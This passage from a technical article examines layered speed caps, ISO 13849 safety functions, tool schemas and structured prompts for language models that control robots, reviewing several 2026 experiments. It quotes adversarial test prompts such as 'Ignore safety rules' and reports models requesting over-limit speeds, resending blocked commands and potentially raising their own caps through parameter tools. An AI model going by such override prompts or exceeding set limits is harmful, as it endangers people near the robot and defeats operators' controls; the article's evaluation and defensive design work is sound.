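| Safety-rated function | The robot's measured motion, whatever caused it | Dangers that don't involve excess speed or force | That the robot has stopped |

The tool server is the program that offers tools to the model, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for this purpose. It receives the whole call, so it can return the reason for a rejection, but it cannot control commands that bypass it.

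In ROS 2, programs exchange velocity commands through a named channel called a topic, typically `/cmd_vel`. A cap on that topic limits commands from a language model, a joystick or a forgotten test script, but not commands sent on a different topic.

The controller sits closer to the motors than the path planner does. ros2_control, a control framework for ROS 2, includes a limiter for wheeled robots that can restrict speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). The limiter overwrites the requested velocity with the permitted one. Each limit has its own on/off setting, so an engineer has to check that it is on. Limits in a path planner's settings are weaker, because they restrict only the speeds that the planner chooses.

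If a software speed cap is a parameter and the model has a tool that can write parameters, the model can raise its own cap.

The safe value belongs in the last layer, and each layer above it needs a lower cap. For the arm in the example, the safety-rated limit could be 0.15 m/s, the controller's cap 0.13, the tool server's cap 0.12 and the default 0.10. With this order, an ordinary mistake by the model produces an error message, and the robot stops abruptly only if something else has gone wrong. If the tool server's cap were the highest of the three, it could accept a speed that a lower layer then reduces without explanation.

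Many systems lack even the first layer. According to *LEASH* (2026), which proposes a safety layer that works with any model, current frameworks for robot agents have safety checks only for workspace bounds, step sizes or collisions, if they have any.

### Why the last layer must not depend on the model

The safety-rated function has to work when every other layer has failed. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades such functions by performance level, from a to e, with each level corresponding to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The rates below come from IDEC, a maker of safety components, and the last column converts them into years of continuous operation.

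| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A dangerous failure here means the function would not act when needed, for example because a speed monitor no longer detects excess speed. It can injure someone only if the robot also moves too fast near them while the monitor is faulty.

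The required performance level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid it. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), avoidance is rated as scarcely possible if the hazard arises too fast, the person has no room to escape, or the person can't perceive the hazard. An arm that can accelerate without warning when a model issues a command may well meet the first condition. Texas Instruments (2022) puts typical industrial machinery at level d, and in some cases e.

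The level also depends on the system's structure, which the standard divides into categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, and category 2 adds tests that detect faults in it. Category 3 has two channels plus diagnostics, so one fault can't disable the function, and category 4 must also withstand a buildup of undetected faults. In a two-channel speed monitor, for example, two sensors measure the joint's motion, two processors check the readings, and either processor can cut the power.

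A safety function covers the whole chain, from the sensor through the logic to the part that switches the power. DGUV lists what an engineer has to specify for it. For the arm in the example, the trigger could be a measured tool speed above 0.15 m/s and the reaction a controlled stop, with a permitted response time of 100 milliseconds. If the power fails, brakes hold the arm, and it restarts only after a person presses a reset button. The engineer leaves the language model out of this specification because the function has to work the same way whichever program sent the command.

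A language model could hardly be part of such a safety function. The standard's software section has no specific requirements for software that uses AI, so it doesn't explain how to assess a model for a performance level. Testing alone would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that a system has less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, a tester would need to run it for about 3 million hours, or 342 years, without a dangerous failure. Makers of safety relays instead calculate the failure rate from data on the components and the known structure of the circuit. No comparable data exist for a language model, and its supplier may replace it within months.

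The standard also doesn't provide for a model that adjusts the safety-rated limits to suit each task, because its rules on setting safety parameters through software cover manual entry by authorised people and exclude automated settings. It doesn't cover IT security either, although DGUV notes that security problems can affect safety functions. An engineer should therefore keep the safety configuration off any network that the model can reach.

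A check can be independent of the model without being safety-rated. *CT-SAFR* (2026) describes a rule-based layer that checks joint limits, joint speeds, forces and distances to people without using the model's reasoning, and calls it a "hard safety boundary". The layer requires the robot to stay at least 1.5 m from an active worker and 0.8 m from a stationary one. The paper reports 99.8% accuracy for its collision detection. At one check per second, that would mean about seven errors an hour. Many of these would be false alarms or harmless, but level d requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

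In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the language model only at the design stage, to turn the text of the ISO standard into a rule that a program can check. At run time, two small computers separately process camera images, estimate how far away people are and send signals to the robot's controls. The arm slows down when someone is near, and brakes and then loses power if they come too close.

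The rule requires a distance of at least

*d* = *v*_max × *T*_stop + 1.5 × *d*_brake

where *v*_max is the fastest speed at which person and robot approach each other, *T*_stop is the delay between image and signal, and *d*_brake is the robot's braking distance. The delay averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, and the longest was 58. When Huang and colleagues introduced faults, the system detected a stalled AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38. It took 2 seconds to report a sensor fault because of a deliberate threshold that filters out brief disturbances. Recovery from severe faults took about 40 seconds, during which the second computer kept working.

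Huang and colleagues describe this as a path towards category 3 and level d, without claiming certification. The system is still far from meeting those requirements. They timed 10,000 cycles, or about six minutes of operation at 35 milliseconds each. They also don't report how often the system fails to detect a person, and two computers running the same detector are likely to miss the same people.

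The distance rule itself may require too little separation. Suppose the example arm moves at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The rule requires a gap of 0.52 m. But the person keeps walking for the 0.3 seconds the arm needs to brake, so the gap closes by 0.88 m. An engineer would have to catch this error before the rule went into the safety system.

### The ROSClaw experiment

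*ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) tested a speed cap between language models and real robots. ROSClaw connects OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents, to ROS 2. The experiment used the TurtleBot3 Waffle Pi (a small wheeled robot), the Unitree Go2 (a quadruped) and the Unitree G1 (a humanoid). The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which now have more capable successors.

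Cardenas and colleagues call the interface a contract. It has four parts: a fixed set of tool schemas, a component that converts sensor data into a standard form, a validator that returns ALLOW or BLOCK with a reason for each call, and a log that also records blocked calls. All the models got the same tools, limits and prompt, which told them to check the sensors, obey the limits, explain their reasoning and replan if blocked.

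The caps were 1.0 m/s for driving and 1.5 rad/s for turning. The validator rejected faster commands rather than reducing them to the cap. It also enforced an allowlist of permitted channels and actions. On the TurtleBot3, a model could send velocity commands, ask the navigation software to drive to a point, and read the sensors. The experimenters disabled parameter writes, so the models couldn't change the robot's settings. The speed caps applied only to direct velocity commands; the navigation software set its own speed.

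Of the 40 tasks, 20 were ordinary instructions, such as "Move forward 1 m". Ten were open-ended, such as "Shake and bake", an American idiom for hurrying up. Ten were adversarial, such as "Ignore safety rules" and "Maximum speed, no limits". Each model attempted every task ten times on the TurtleBot3. The models completed between 66.8% (Llama) and 86.5% (Claude) of the ordinary tasks.

The results for the adversarial prompts are below. Overspeed is the median ratio of requested speed to the cap, among prompts where the model exceeded a speed limit.

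| Model | Prompts with a blocked action, TurtleBot3 | Blocked calls per prompt | Overspeed | Prompts with a blocked action, Go2 | Prompts with a blocked action, G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 0.18 | 1.22 | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 0.32 | 1.28 | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 0.78 | 1.44 | 34% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 1.21 | 1.57 | 48% | 54% |

Llama's rate was nearly five times that of GPT-5.2, far more than chance could explain, but the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 could easily be chance. The percentages include calls that the allowlist blocked, so they don't measure how often the requested speed was too high. Cardenas and colleagues attribute the higher rates on the two legged robots to their larger range of actions, which gives a model more ways to break the rules.

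These rates also don't measure hallucination, because a model that requests 1.5 m/s after a user demands maximum speed is doing what the user asked. The experiment doesn't report how often a model invents an excessive speed during an ordinary task.

Rejection often failed to correct the model at once. Prompts with a block averaged two to three blocked calls each, calculated by dividing the blocked calls per prompt by the share of prompts with a block. In 19% of all failed tasks, the model kept resending blocked commands unchanged (4% for Claude and 31% for Llama). If those shares hold for the ordinary TurtleBot3 tasks, about one of Claude's 200 runs and about 20 of Llama's failed this way. ROSClaw had no mechanism to break such loops, though the team plans to limit retries.

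A speed cap does not address the two other main causes of failure. Malformed arguments, such as text in a velocity field, accounted for 38% of Llama's failures and 8% of Claude's. The wrong type of action accounted for 26% of failures, mostly on the legged robots.

Cardenas and colleagues report that the validator intercepted 100% of out-of-policy actions, but they counted an action as out of policy only if the validator blocked it, so the rate had to be 100%. Any dangerous command the validator let through would count as permitted. For instance, driving into someone's ankles at 0.9 m/s would be within policy unless the experimenters had switched on an optional guard that blocks forward motion within 35 cm of an obstacle. Testing the interception rate would require an independent measurement, such as the robot's actual speed, or a set of commands that people had already classified as dangerous.

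The driving cap also did little on the TurtleBot3. Its maker, ROBOTIS, lists the Waffle Pi's top speed as 0.26 m/s, and the cap was nearly four times that. If the validator had let through a request for 1.57 m/s, the robot would still have moved at about 0.26 m/s. The turning cap was more useful, because the robot can turn at up to 1.82 rad/s.

In this case the caps were in the wrong order. The validator allowed driving speeds up to 1.0 m/s, but the motors couldn't exceed 0.26 m/s, so the hardware silently capped any faster command. In the "Shake and bake" task, Claude commanded 0.5 m/s, which the validator permitted but the robot could not reach. Distance errors on simple moves averaged 6 to 19 cm, so the mismatch didn't throw those off badly. A simulator may not reveal the problem, since Roshan (2021), in the ROS forum question *Max velocity of turtlebot*, reports driving a simulated Waffle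 Pi at 0.5 m/s.

### Does it help to show the model its limits?

Cardenas and colleagues also compared ROSClaw with ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Both ran GPT-5.2 on the TurtleBot3 with the same caps. The validator enforced the caps in both test conditions, but the model could see their numerical values in only one.

| Framework | Limits visible to the model | Adversarial prompts with a blocked action | Blocked calls per prompt | Ordinary tasks completed |
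|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSClaw | No | 12% | 0.27 | 82.5% |
| ROSClaw | Yes | 9% | 0.18 | 84.0% |
| ROSA | No | 22% | 0.52 | 73.0% |
| ROSA | Yes | 14% | 0.34 | 75.5% |

The data are too weak to support Cardenas and colleagues' conclusion that making the limits visible directly affects safety behaviour. If visibility had no effect, a difference at least as large as 12% against 9% would still arise about 65% of the time with 100 prompts per condition (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.65). For ROSA's 22% against 14%, the figure is about 20%, and for both frameworks pooled it is about 15%. These calculations overstate the evidence, because the 100 prompts were ten prompts repeated ten times, and repeats tend to give similar results.

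The effect may still be real. The rate of blocked prompts, the number of blocked calls and the completion rate all improved in both frameworks, and a model plausibly stays within a limit more often when given its value. An experiment would need about 360 independent prompts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 22% to 14%, and about 1,600 for a drop from 12% to 9%.

The comparison between the frameworks is also uncertain. When the limits are visible in both, the difference between 9% and 14% could easily be due to chance. ROSClaw's advantage on ordinary tasks, 84.0% against 75.5%, has borderline statistical significance even if every run is treated as independent.

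Showing the limits has almost no downside, so there is little reason to hide them. But the cap still has to be enforced, because GPT-5.2 had an action blocked on 9 to 14% of the adversarial prompts even when the limits were shown.

### Speed caps on models that output motion directly

A VLA can't act on an error message, so the practical choices are clamping and stopping. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested a clamp called SafeContract on three small robot policies in simulation. The paper also notes that OpenVLA, a well-known open VLA, has a deployment script that sends the model's raw outputs to the motors without checking their range.

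SafeContract clips each joint's target to the permitted range, limits how far the target may move from the previous one, and then clips to the range again. The second clip matters only if the previous position was already out of range. Suppose a joint may move between 0 and 1, by at most 0.05 per step, but is currently at 1.2. If the policy outputs a target of 0.9, the speed limit changes it to 1.15, which is still out of range. The final clip then sets the target to 1.0, a jump of 0.2, which is four times the speed limit. The position limit therefore overrides the speed limit when the two conflict. Near a person, an engineer might prefer the reverse, so that the joint returns slowly.

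| Policy and task | Episodes per condition | Success without clamp | Success with clamp | Speed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, pushing a block | 200 | 58% | 57% | 772 |
| VQ-BeT, pushing a block | 200 | 56.5% | 54.5% | 1,847 |
| ACT, passing a cube between two arms | 50 | 62% | 56% | 4,758 |

Gupta describes this as enforcement without significant degradation. All three policies did slightly worse with the clamp, though none of the drops is statistically significant. For ACT, with 50 episodes per condition, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of about 13. The clamp may well have little effect on performance, but these tests can't show that performance is unaffected.

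Gupta also tested whether speed violations predict task failure, using the probability that a failed episode has more violations than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The values were 0.69 for VQ-BeT, 0.52 for ACT and 0.41 for Diffusion Policy. Frequent reversals of direction were a much better predictor, at 0.79 to 0.93. Many failed motions were slow and smooth. These results are a good reason not to use a speed cap to detect errors, but they don't show how well the cap limits harm, because Gupta counted failed tasks, not hard impacts.

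The clamp reduces performance only slightly, partly because of where Gupta set the speed limits. He set each joint's limit at the 99th percentile of the speeds in expert demonstrations, so a policy that moves like the experts rarely reaches it. He warns that a common hand-picked limit would clip a significant share of the experts' own actions. A limit based on what a hand can tolerate may be far lower than one based on how experts move, and it would reduce performance more.

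The result also depends on how often the policy gets new observations. These policies receive observations of a clamped motion's effect within a fraction of a second and can correct for it, even without a report of the clamp. A language model that issues one long motion and then waits for the next picture can't correct until the motion is over, so its tool has to report the clamp.

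## Which errors does a tool schema stop?

Unlike a speed cap, which checks one number, a tool schema can check every argument in a call, including those with no safe maximum, such as an object's name. Engineers usually write tool schemas in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing structured data. The schema below defines a tool that moves the gripper to a point above an object, using the example arm's default speed of 0.10 m/s and cap of 0.12 m/s.

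```json
{
  "name": "move_above",
  "description": "Move the gripper to a point directly above an object.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "object_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["blue_cup", "plate", "spoon"]
      },
      "height_above_table_m": {
        "type": "number", "minimum": 0.05, "maximum": 0.60
      },
      "speed_m_per_s": {
        "type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 0.12,
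        "default": 0.10
      }
    },
    "required": ["object_id", "height_above_table_m"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `enum` field lists the allowed values, here the three objects on the table. The `required` field lists the arguments that the model must supply, here all of them except the speed. The last line, `additionalProperties: false`, forbids arguments that the schema doesn't define. Without this line, a call with an invented argument such as `max_force_n: 5` would pass, the tool would probably ignore the argument, and the model would plan its next steps around a force limit that doesn't exist.

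### Five faulty calls

Suppose the user asks for the blue cup, which is 10 cm tall, and a sensible call would send the gripper to a height of 0.20 m.

| Object | Height | Speed | What is wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `red_cup` | 0.20 | – | There is no red cup | Rejected: not in the list |
| `blue_cup` | "high" | – | The height is a word | Rejected: not a number |
| `blue_cup` | 0.20 | 250 | The model means 250 mm/s | Rejected: above the maximum |
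| `blue_cup` | 0.08 | – | The gripper would hit the cup | Accepted |
| `plate` | 0.20 | – | The user asked for the cup | Accepted |

The schema misses the last two errors because it contains neither the height of the cup nor the user's request. A few extra lines in the validator could catch the height of 0.08 m by comparing it with the object's measured height. The plate error is harder to catch because the code would have to interpret the request.

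The schema rejects the speed of 250 only because it sets a maximum. A schema that checked only types would accept 250 because it is a number. If the model corrects only the unit, its next call will set the speed to 0.25 m/s, which is still too fast. The error message should therefore give the unit and the permitted range.

Putting the unit in the argument's name makes unit errors less likely, but a validator can't tell which unit the model used. It can only check whether the number is within the permitted range, though a narrow range catches many unit errors. In this schema, the largest permitted height and speed are each 12 times the smallest. If the model confuses metres with centimetres or millimetres, its number is off by a factor of 100 or 1,000, so any value that would have been valid in the right unit falls outside the range. Confusing metres with feet changes the number by a factor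 of only 3.3, so some of those errors will pass.

For catching unit errors, a schema's minimum speed matters as much as its maximum. If a model sends a speed of 0.1 in metres per second to a tool that expects millimetres per second and has no minimum, the call passes and the arm takes 100 minutes to travel 0.6 m.

Coordinates are harder to check because their range usually includes zero. Suppose a tool expects an x-coordinate between −600 and 600 mm, measured from the robot's base, and the model sends 0.42, a value in metres. The value is in range, so the gripper moves towards x = 0.42 mm instead of 420 mm. Metres are the safer unit for coordinates, because the validator would reject 420 if the tool expected metres.

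`NaN` ("not a number") can get past a carelessly written range check. Python's standard JSON parser accepts it, although the JSON standard doesn't allow it, and any greater-than or less-than comparison with `NaN` is false. A validator that rejects speeds greater than 0.12 will therefore let `NaN` through, while one that accepts only speeds between 0.01 and 0.12 will reject it.

### Making the model's output fit the schema

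The tool server's validator checks a call after the model has written it. Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model is still writing. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes constrained decoding as the technique behind strict mode for its Claude models.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero, scales up the other probabilities to add up to 1, and picks the next token from the tokens that are left.

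Suppose the model is about to write the object's name, and its probabilities are 90% for `red_cup`, 6% for `blue_cup`, 3% for `plate` and 1% for `spoon`. (For simplicity, each name counts as one token.) The schema rules out `red_cup` because it isn't on the list of allowed objects, so the other three probabilities rise to 60%, 30% and 10%. The model is now certain to name an object on the list.

For a robot, this can be worse than a rejected call. A validator would have rejected the red cup, and the model could have looked at the table again. With constrained decoding, the same mistake produces a valid call for a different object, and no schema check can find it afterwards. In the harm formula, the error rate *p* falls, but the remaining errors are harder to catch, so *c* falls too. The 90% is only illustrative, and a model that has read the list of objects will usually give a lower probability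 to one that isn't on it. An option such as `not_found` is still worth adding to the list, because it makes the tool return a new picture instead of moving the arm.

Constrained decoding can hide a wrong unit in the same way. A model that would have written 250 has to write a value between 0.01 and 0.12 instead, perhaps 0.12 or 0.025. The validator then receives an ordinary speed, with no sign that the model was using millimetres.

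A strict format can also make an answer worse by forcing the model to write a number before working it out. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, its strict mode produces arguments in the order the schema lists them. If the height comes first, the model has to commit to it, and an explanation in a later argument can't change it. An engineer can avoid this by putting a free-text argument first, such as the statement of intent that Du and colleagues required with every call. Models that reason before they answer are less affected, because they can work out the height before writing the call. Reasoning first deals with the most obvious cause of worse answers, but only a comparison of the same robot tasks with and without strict mode could show that it does no harm.

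Constrained decoding works well for the form of a call. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) that GPT-4o, its new model at the time, followed complex schemas 100% of the time in strict mode, compared with less than 40% for a GPT-4 model from 2023. Constrained decoding doesn't account for all of the improvement, since OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand such schemas better. The test also measured only whether the output fitted the schema, so the call for the plate would count as a success.

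### Do providers enforce the numeric limits?

OpenAI's strict mode covers the numeric limits. Its documentation lists `minimum` and `maximum` as supported keywords, except for fine-tuned models (models that a customer has trained further). A current OpenAI model in strict mode therefore shouldn't be able to send a speed of 250 to the example tool.

A Claude model could still request a force or speed above the maximum set in a tool schema. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists numerical constraints as unsupported, and AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lists `minimum` and `maximum` among the features its own structured outputs don't support.

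According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, most of the company's helper libraries remove the limits before sending the schema and add them to the argument's description as text instead. A maximum of 0.12 becomes the note `{maximum: 0.12}`. This note probably makes an excessive speed less likely, but the model can still write 250. Only some of the helpers then check the finished response against the original limits, so an engineer who assumes that the library does this check may have no enforced maximum. These helpers handle data output rather than tool calls, but strict tool calls have the same schema limitations.

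Support for schema keywords also changes over time. An old version of Microsoft's *Structured outputs*, which covers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, listed `minimum` and `maximum` as unsupported. The same schema can therefore be enforced differently depending on the model, cloud service and date.

| Part of the schema | OpenAI, strict mode | Claude, strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Types and required arguments | Enforced | Enforced |
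| List of allowed objects | Enforced | Enforced |
| Minimum and maximum | Enforced, except for fine-tuned models | Not enforced during decoding |
| Default | Not among the listed keywords | No guarantee that anything applies it |

The `default` field is the easiest to misunderstand. In JSON Schema it only describes a value, and a validator doesn't have to fill that value in. The source code of *claude-agent 0.2.25*, a third-party library on Docs.rs, contains a note from late 2025 that Claude's structured outputs accept `default` for all types. This means that a schema containing it won't cause an error, but a missing speed won't necessarily be set to 0.10.

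OpenAI's strict mode requires every argument, so the model can't leave the speed out. An engineer can imitate an optional argument by allowing either a number or `null`, and the model writes `null` instead of choosing a speed. The tool server then has to replace `null` with 0.10 rather than zero, because MoveIt would treat zero as full speed.

A robot's tool server should check every argument itself, even though both companies advertise strict mode as a way to avoid checking and retrying badly formatted output. Skipping those checks is reasonable for a program that extracts names from emails, but a robot's server may later receive calls from a different model, and even strict mode has exceptions. OpenAI warns that the output may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit before finishing. The server should also wait for the complete call before it moves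 the arm. OpenAI lets programs read arguments while the model is still writing them, so a server that acts too early could read a height of 0.20 as 0.

### When the model repeats a rejected call

A rejection helps only if the model then changes the call. In *RoboHarness-RL*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulation with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight vision-language model. They first trained it to imitate successful runs by GPT-6 Astra. In one episode, the imitation-trained model sent invalid arguments to a calculation tool, received an error, and kept sending nearly the same call until it reached its call limit.

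Li and colleagues then trained the model further by reinforcement learning, rewarding completed tasks and penalizing invalid calls. In the same situation, the new version rewrote the call and finished the task. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of two-armed manipulation tasks, pointless repeats fell from 10.4% to 2.8% of calls, and task success rose from 31.2% to 44.0%. On LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated single-arm tasks, repeats fell from 9.1% to 5.7%. The repeat rates also include repeated camera queries and retries of failed motions, so they don't measure how often the model ignored a schema error.

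Most people who connect a model to a robot can't retrain the model, but they can copy this system's separate list of rejected calls and the reason for each. The list keeps this information available to the model after older messages have dropped out of its context. The tool server can also count identical rejected calls and ask a person for help after the second or third.

### A robot that pours drinks

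Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, tested a schema as part of a complete system on a real robot arm, a UFactory 850. The arm poured water, coffee beans and solid objects such as eggs from one container into another. The language model was Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025.

For a clear instruction, the model only chose which container to pour from and which to pour into, and stated whether the task involved pouring. Software then ran a fixed sequence of picking up, moving, pouring and putting down. If the instruction was ambiguous, for example because there were two cups, the model could query the cameras or ask the user, but it had no access to the tools that move the arm. If the ambiguity remained, the system stopped.

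The tool server checked each call in three stages:

1. Are all the required arguments present, and do they have the right types?
2. Are numbers such as the tilt angle and the duration within their permitted ranges?
3. Is the named object in the scene that the cameras have registered?

The last stage works like the list of objects in the example schema, but its list comes from the cameras and changes with the scene. If a call passed all three stages, the software filled in a motion template and tested the whole motion against a 3D model of the scene. The arm moved only if the motion was within reach and free of collisions.

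Hong and colleagues compared the full system with four alternatives. The scripted version ran a fixed program without a language model. In the version without a task graph, the model chose the order of the steps. The third version could not recover from problems by returning the arm to a known safe pose between risky steps, and the fourth could not try again after a failure. Each version attempted each task ten times.

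| Task | Full system | Scripted | No task graph | No safe pose | No retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 80% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Several sources | 70% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Several materials | 80% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| Cluttered scene | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Average | 72.5% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 40.0% | 25.0% |

With ten trials per cell, the results for single tasks are very noisy. Over all 40 trials, the full system succeeded 29 times and the version without retries 10 times, a gap far too large to put down to chance. The gap between the full system and the version without a safe pose (16 successes) is also unlikely to be chance. The advantage over the scripted version (20 successes) is less certain, since a gap that large would arise about 7% of the time if the two were equally good. That probability is about 4% for the version without a task graph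 (19 successes).

The experiment doesn't show what the schema contributed, because every version with a language model kept both the schema checks and the collision test. Hong and colleagues designed schema validation to stop malformed calls before they reach the planner, but they report the share of completed tasks rather than the number of calls the server rejected. The server may have rejected very few, since the model only had to name two containers.

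The large effect of retries has more to do with motion planning than with hallucination. Hong and colleagues explain that many failures were temporary. For example, the planner might find no way to reach one grasp but succeed with another. A system with a perfect language model would have needed those retries too.

An experimenter could isolate the schema's effect by running the same tasks in simulation with the checks on and off, and recording every call the validator would have rejected. The benefit would probably depend on the model, because malformed arguments accounted for a much larger share of Llama's failures than of Claude's in the ROSClaw experiment.

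Hong and colleagues also had the arm move fruit into a bowl, which needed only a new schema and a new motion template. Nine of ten attempts succeeded. In the tenth, the cameras gave the wrong position for an object near the edge of their view, and the gripper hit something as it moved in to grasp. All the checks had used the same wrong position. A list of objects from the cameras can stop a model from naming a cup that isn't there, but any error in the camera data carries over into the list.

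The list can also be out of date. If someone takes the blue cup away after the last picture, its name is still on the list. *RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by linking each grasp the model selects to the current state of the interaction. If the scene changes, the software doesn't treat the old selection as one the arm can still carry out.

### Do higher-level tools reduce errors?

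An engineer also has to choose how much each tool does. A high-level tool such as `pick(object_id)` finds the object, chooses a grasp, and plans and carries out the motion. With a low-level tool such as `move_to`, the model must supply the hand's position at every step.

High-level tools give the model fewer arguments to get wrong. Picking up a cup with `move_to` might take four calls (move above the cup, lower, close the gripper, lift), each with three coordinates and a gripper value, which makes 16 numbers. If the model gets each number wrong 1% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one error is about 15%. `pick("blue_cup")` has only one argument, so at the same error rate the chance is 1%.

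The remaining argument is also easier to check, because a validator can compare the name `red_cup` with a list but can't tell from three coordinates which object the model is targeting. A high-level tool can set its own speed and grip force, so the schema doesn't need arguments for them.

However, the tool can introduce its own errors, which the model may be unable to correct. If `pick` always chooses the highest-scoring grasp and that grasp fails, the model can only call `pick` again.

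Lee and colleagues tested both sides of this choice on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In their system, RobotUse, the software suggests grasps. The model chooses one, previews it and can shift or rotate the gripper before it closes. They compared RobotUse with CaP-X, in which the model writes programs that call functions for seeing and moving. Both systems then attempted the same 40 tasks without the grasp-suggestion tool. In RobotUse, the model instead clicked a point in the image, set a height above it and adjusted the gripper from there.

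| System | Grasp tool | All tasks (40) | Simple (21) | Moderate (13) | Complex (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobotUse | With | 20 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| RobotUse | Without | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| CaP-X | With | 18 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| CaP-X | Without | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Without the grasp tool, CaP-X's task completion rate fell from 45.0% to 17.5% and RobotUse's fell from 50.0% to 37.5%. The drop for CaP-X is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one for RobotUse easily could be, because each version attempted each task only once. The difference between the two drops could also be due to chance, although Lee and colleagues present RobotUse as the more robust system.

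The results support giving the model a grasp tool, at least for finishing tasks. They are weaker evidence about safety, because Lee and colleagues counted completed tasks, and a failed attempt may be harmless.

A broader comparison suggests that a higher-level interface isn't always better. Over 120 attempts per system, Open Robot Skill, which gives the model ready-made skills and tools, completed 20.0%, about the same as mini-SWE (20.8%), in which the model writes code using low-level functions. CaP-X, in which the model writes code using higher-level functions, completed 38.3%, and RobotUse completed 45.0%. The systems differ in many other ways, including when they have to stop. Open Robot Skill, for example, had to stop once an attempt had cost $1.50.

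A high-level tool can introduce an error that no schema would catch. In one RoboLab task, the robot had to pick up a box of butter. The pointing tool in CaP-X, which takes an object's name and returns its position, marked the wrong box. The name was correct, so checking the model's arguments would not have revealed the error. CaP-X failed all three attempts at this task.

RobotUse had a problem too, because its software had recognised only the top of the box. But the model could see the proposed grasp in the image, measured an offset of 27 mm and moved the gripper by 20 mm before closing it. RobotUse succeeded in all three attempts.

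Looking at the image before acting takes time. Attempts with RobotUse averaged 31 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for CaP-X, and RobotUse's model calls cost about three times as much.

A sensible compromise is to combine a high-level tool with a small, bounded correction. The model could call `pick("butter_box")`, see a picture of the planned grasp, and either confirm it or call a second tool that shifts the gripper by at most 30 mm. A correction of that size would have been enough for the box of butter. The limit would also apply to wrong corrections, and the tool would still control speed and force.

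## How much do structured prompts help?

A schema restricts what the model can send. A prompt works earlier, by giving the model the information it needs to choose a sensible call. A structured prompt divides this information into parts, and each part targets different errors. For the robot that fetches the blue cup, the parts might look like this:

| Part | Example | Errors it targets |
|---|---|---|
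| Guidelines | "Use only the listed tools. If the request is ambiguous, ask." | Invented tools, wrong guesses about the request |
| Skill descriptions | "`move_above` moves the gripper above an object. Heights are in metres above the table." | Wrong tool, wrong unit |
| Constraints | "The x-axis points away from the base. Never carry a hot drink over a person." | Misread conventions, valid commands that are dangerous in context |
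| Current state | "On the table: blue_cup, plate, spoon. The gripper is empty." | Objects that don't exist, impossible plans |
| Worked examples | An earlier request with the correct sequence of calls | Missing steps, steps in the wrong order |
| Output format | "Answer with one tool call." | Malformed arguments |

The output format matters less than it used to, because strict mode can enforce it through the schema.

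### Early structured prompts

Roboticists worked out most of these parts in 2022 and 2023. In *ProgPrompt*, Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022) wrote their prompt as the beginning of a Python program that imported the robot's available actions, listed the objects in the room and included three complete programs for other tasks. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, then wrote the program for the new task. The sample programs contained comments explaining each step. They also contained assertions, which check a condition before an action (for example, that the robot is close to the fridge) and take a corrective step if it isn't met.

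In a simulated household with ten tasks, GPT-3 succeeded in 34% of runs with this prompt and 18% without the comments and assertions. With a prompt in ordinary sentences, it never succeeded. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the program format, because GPT-3 also answered in sentences, which a weaker model had to translate into robot actions.

With the full prompt, the simulated robot could execute 84% of the actions in GPT-3's plans, but only 34% of runs succeeded. When the task was to make toast, it could execute every action, yet no run succeeded. The lists of actions and objects helped GPT-3 avoid impossible commands, but many of its plans were still wrong. In a test on a real arm, the model sorted a soup can with the bottles. An object list can't prevent this error, because the can really was on the table.

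In *ChatGPT for Robotics*, Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues (2023) turned the approach into general advice. They recommended describing the functions, constraints, environment, goal and robot's current state, and adding example solutions. They also showed that ChatGPT invented function arguments when the function descriptions were incomplete.

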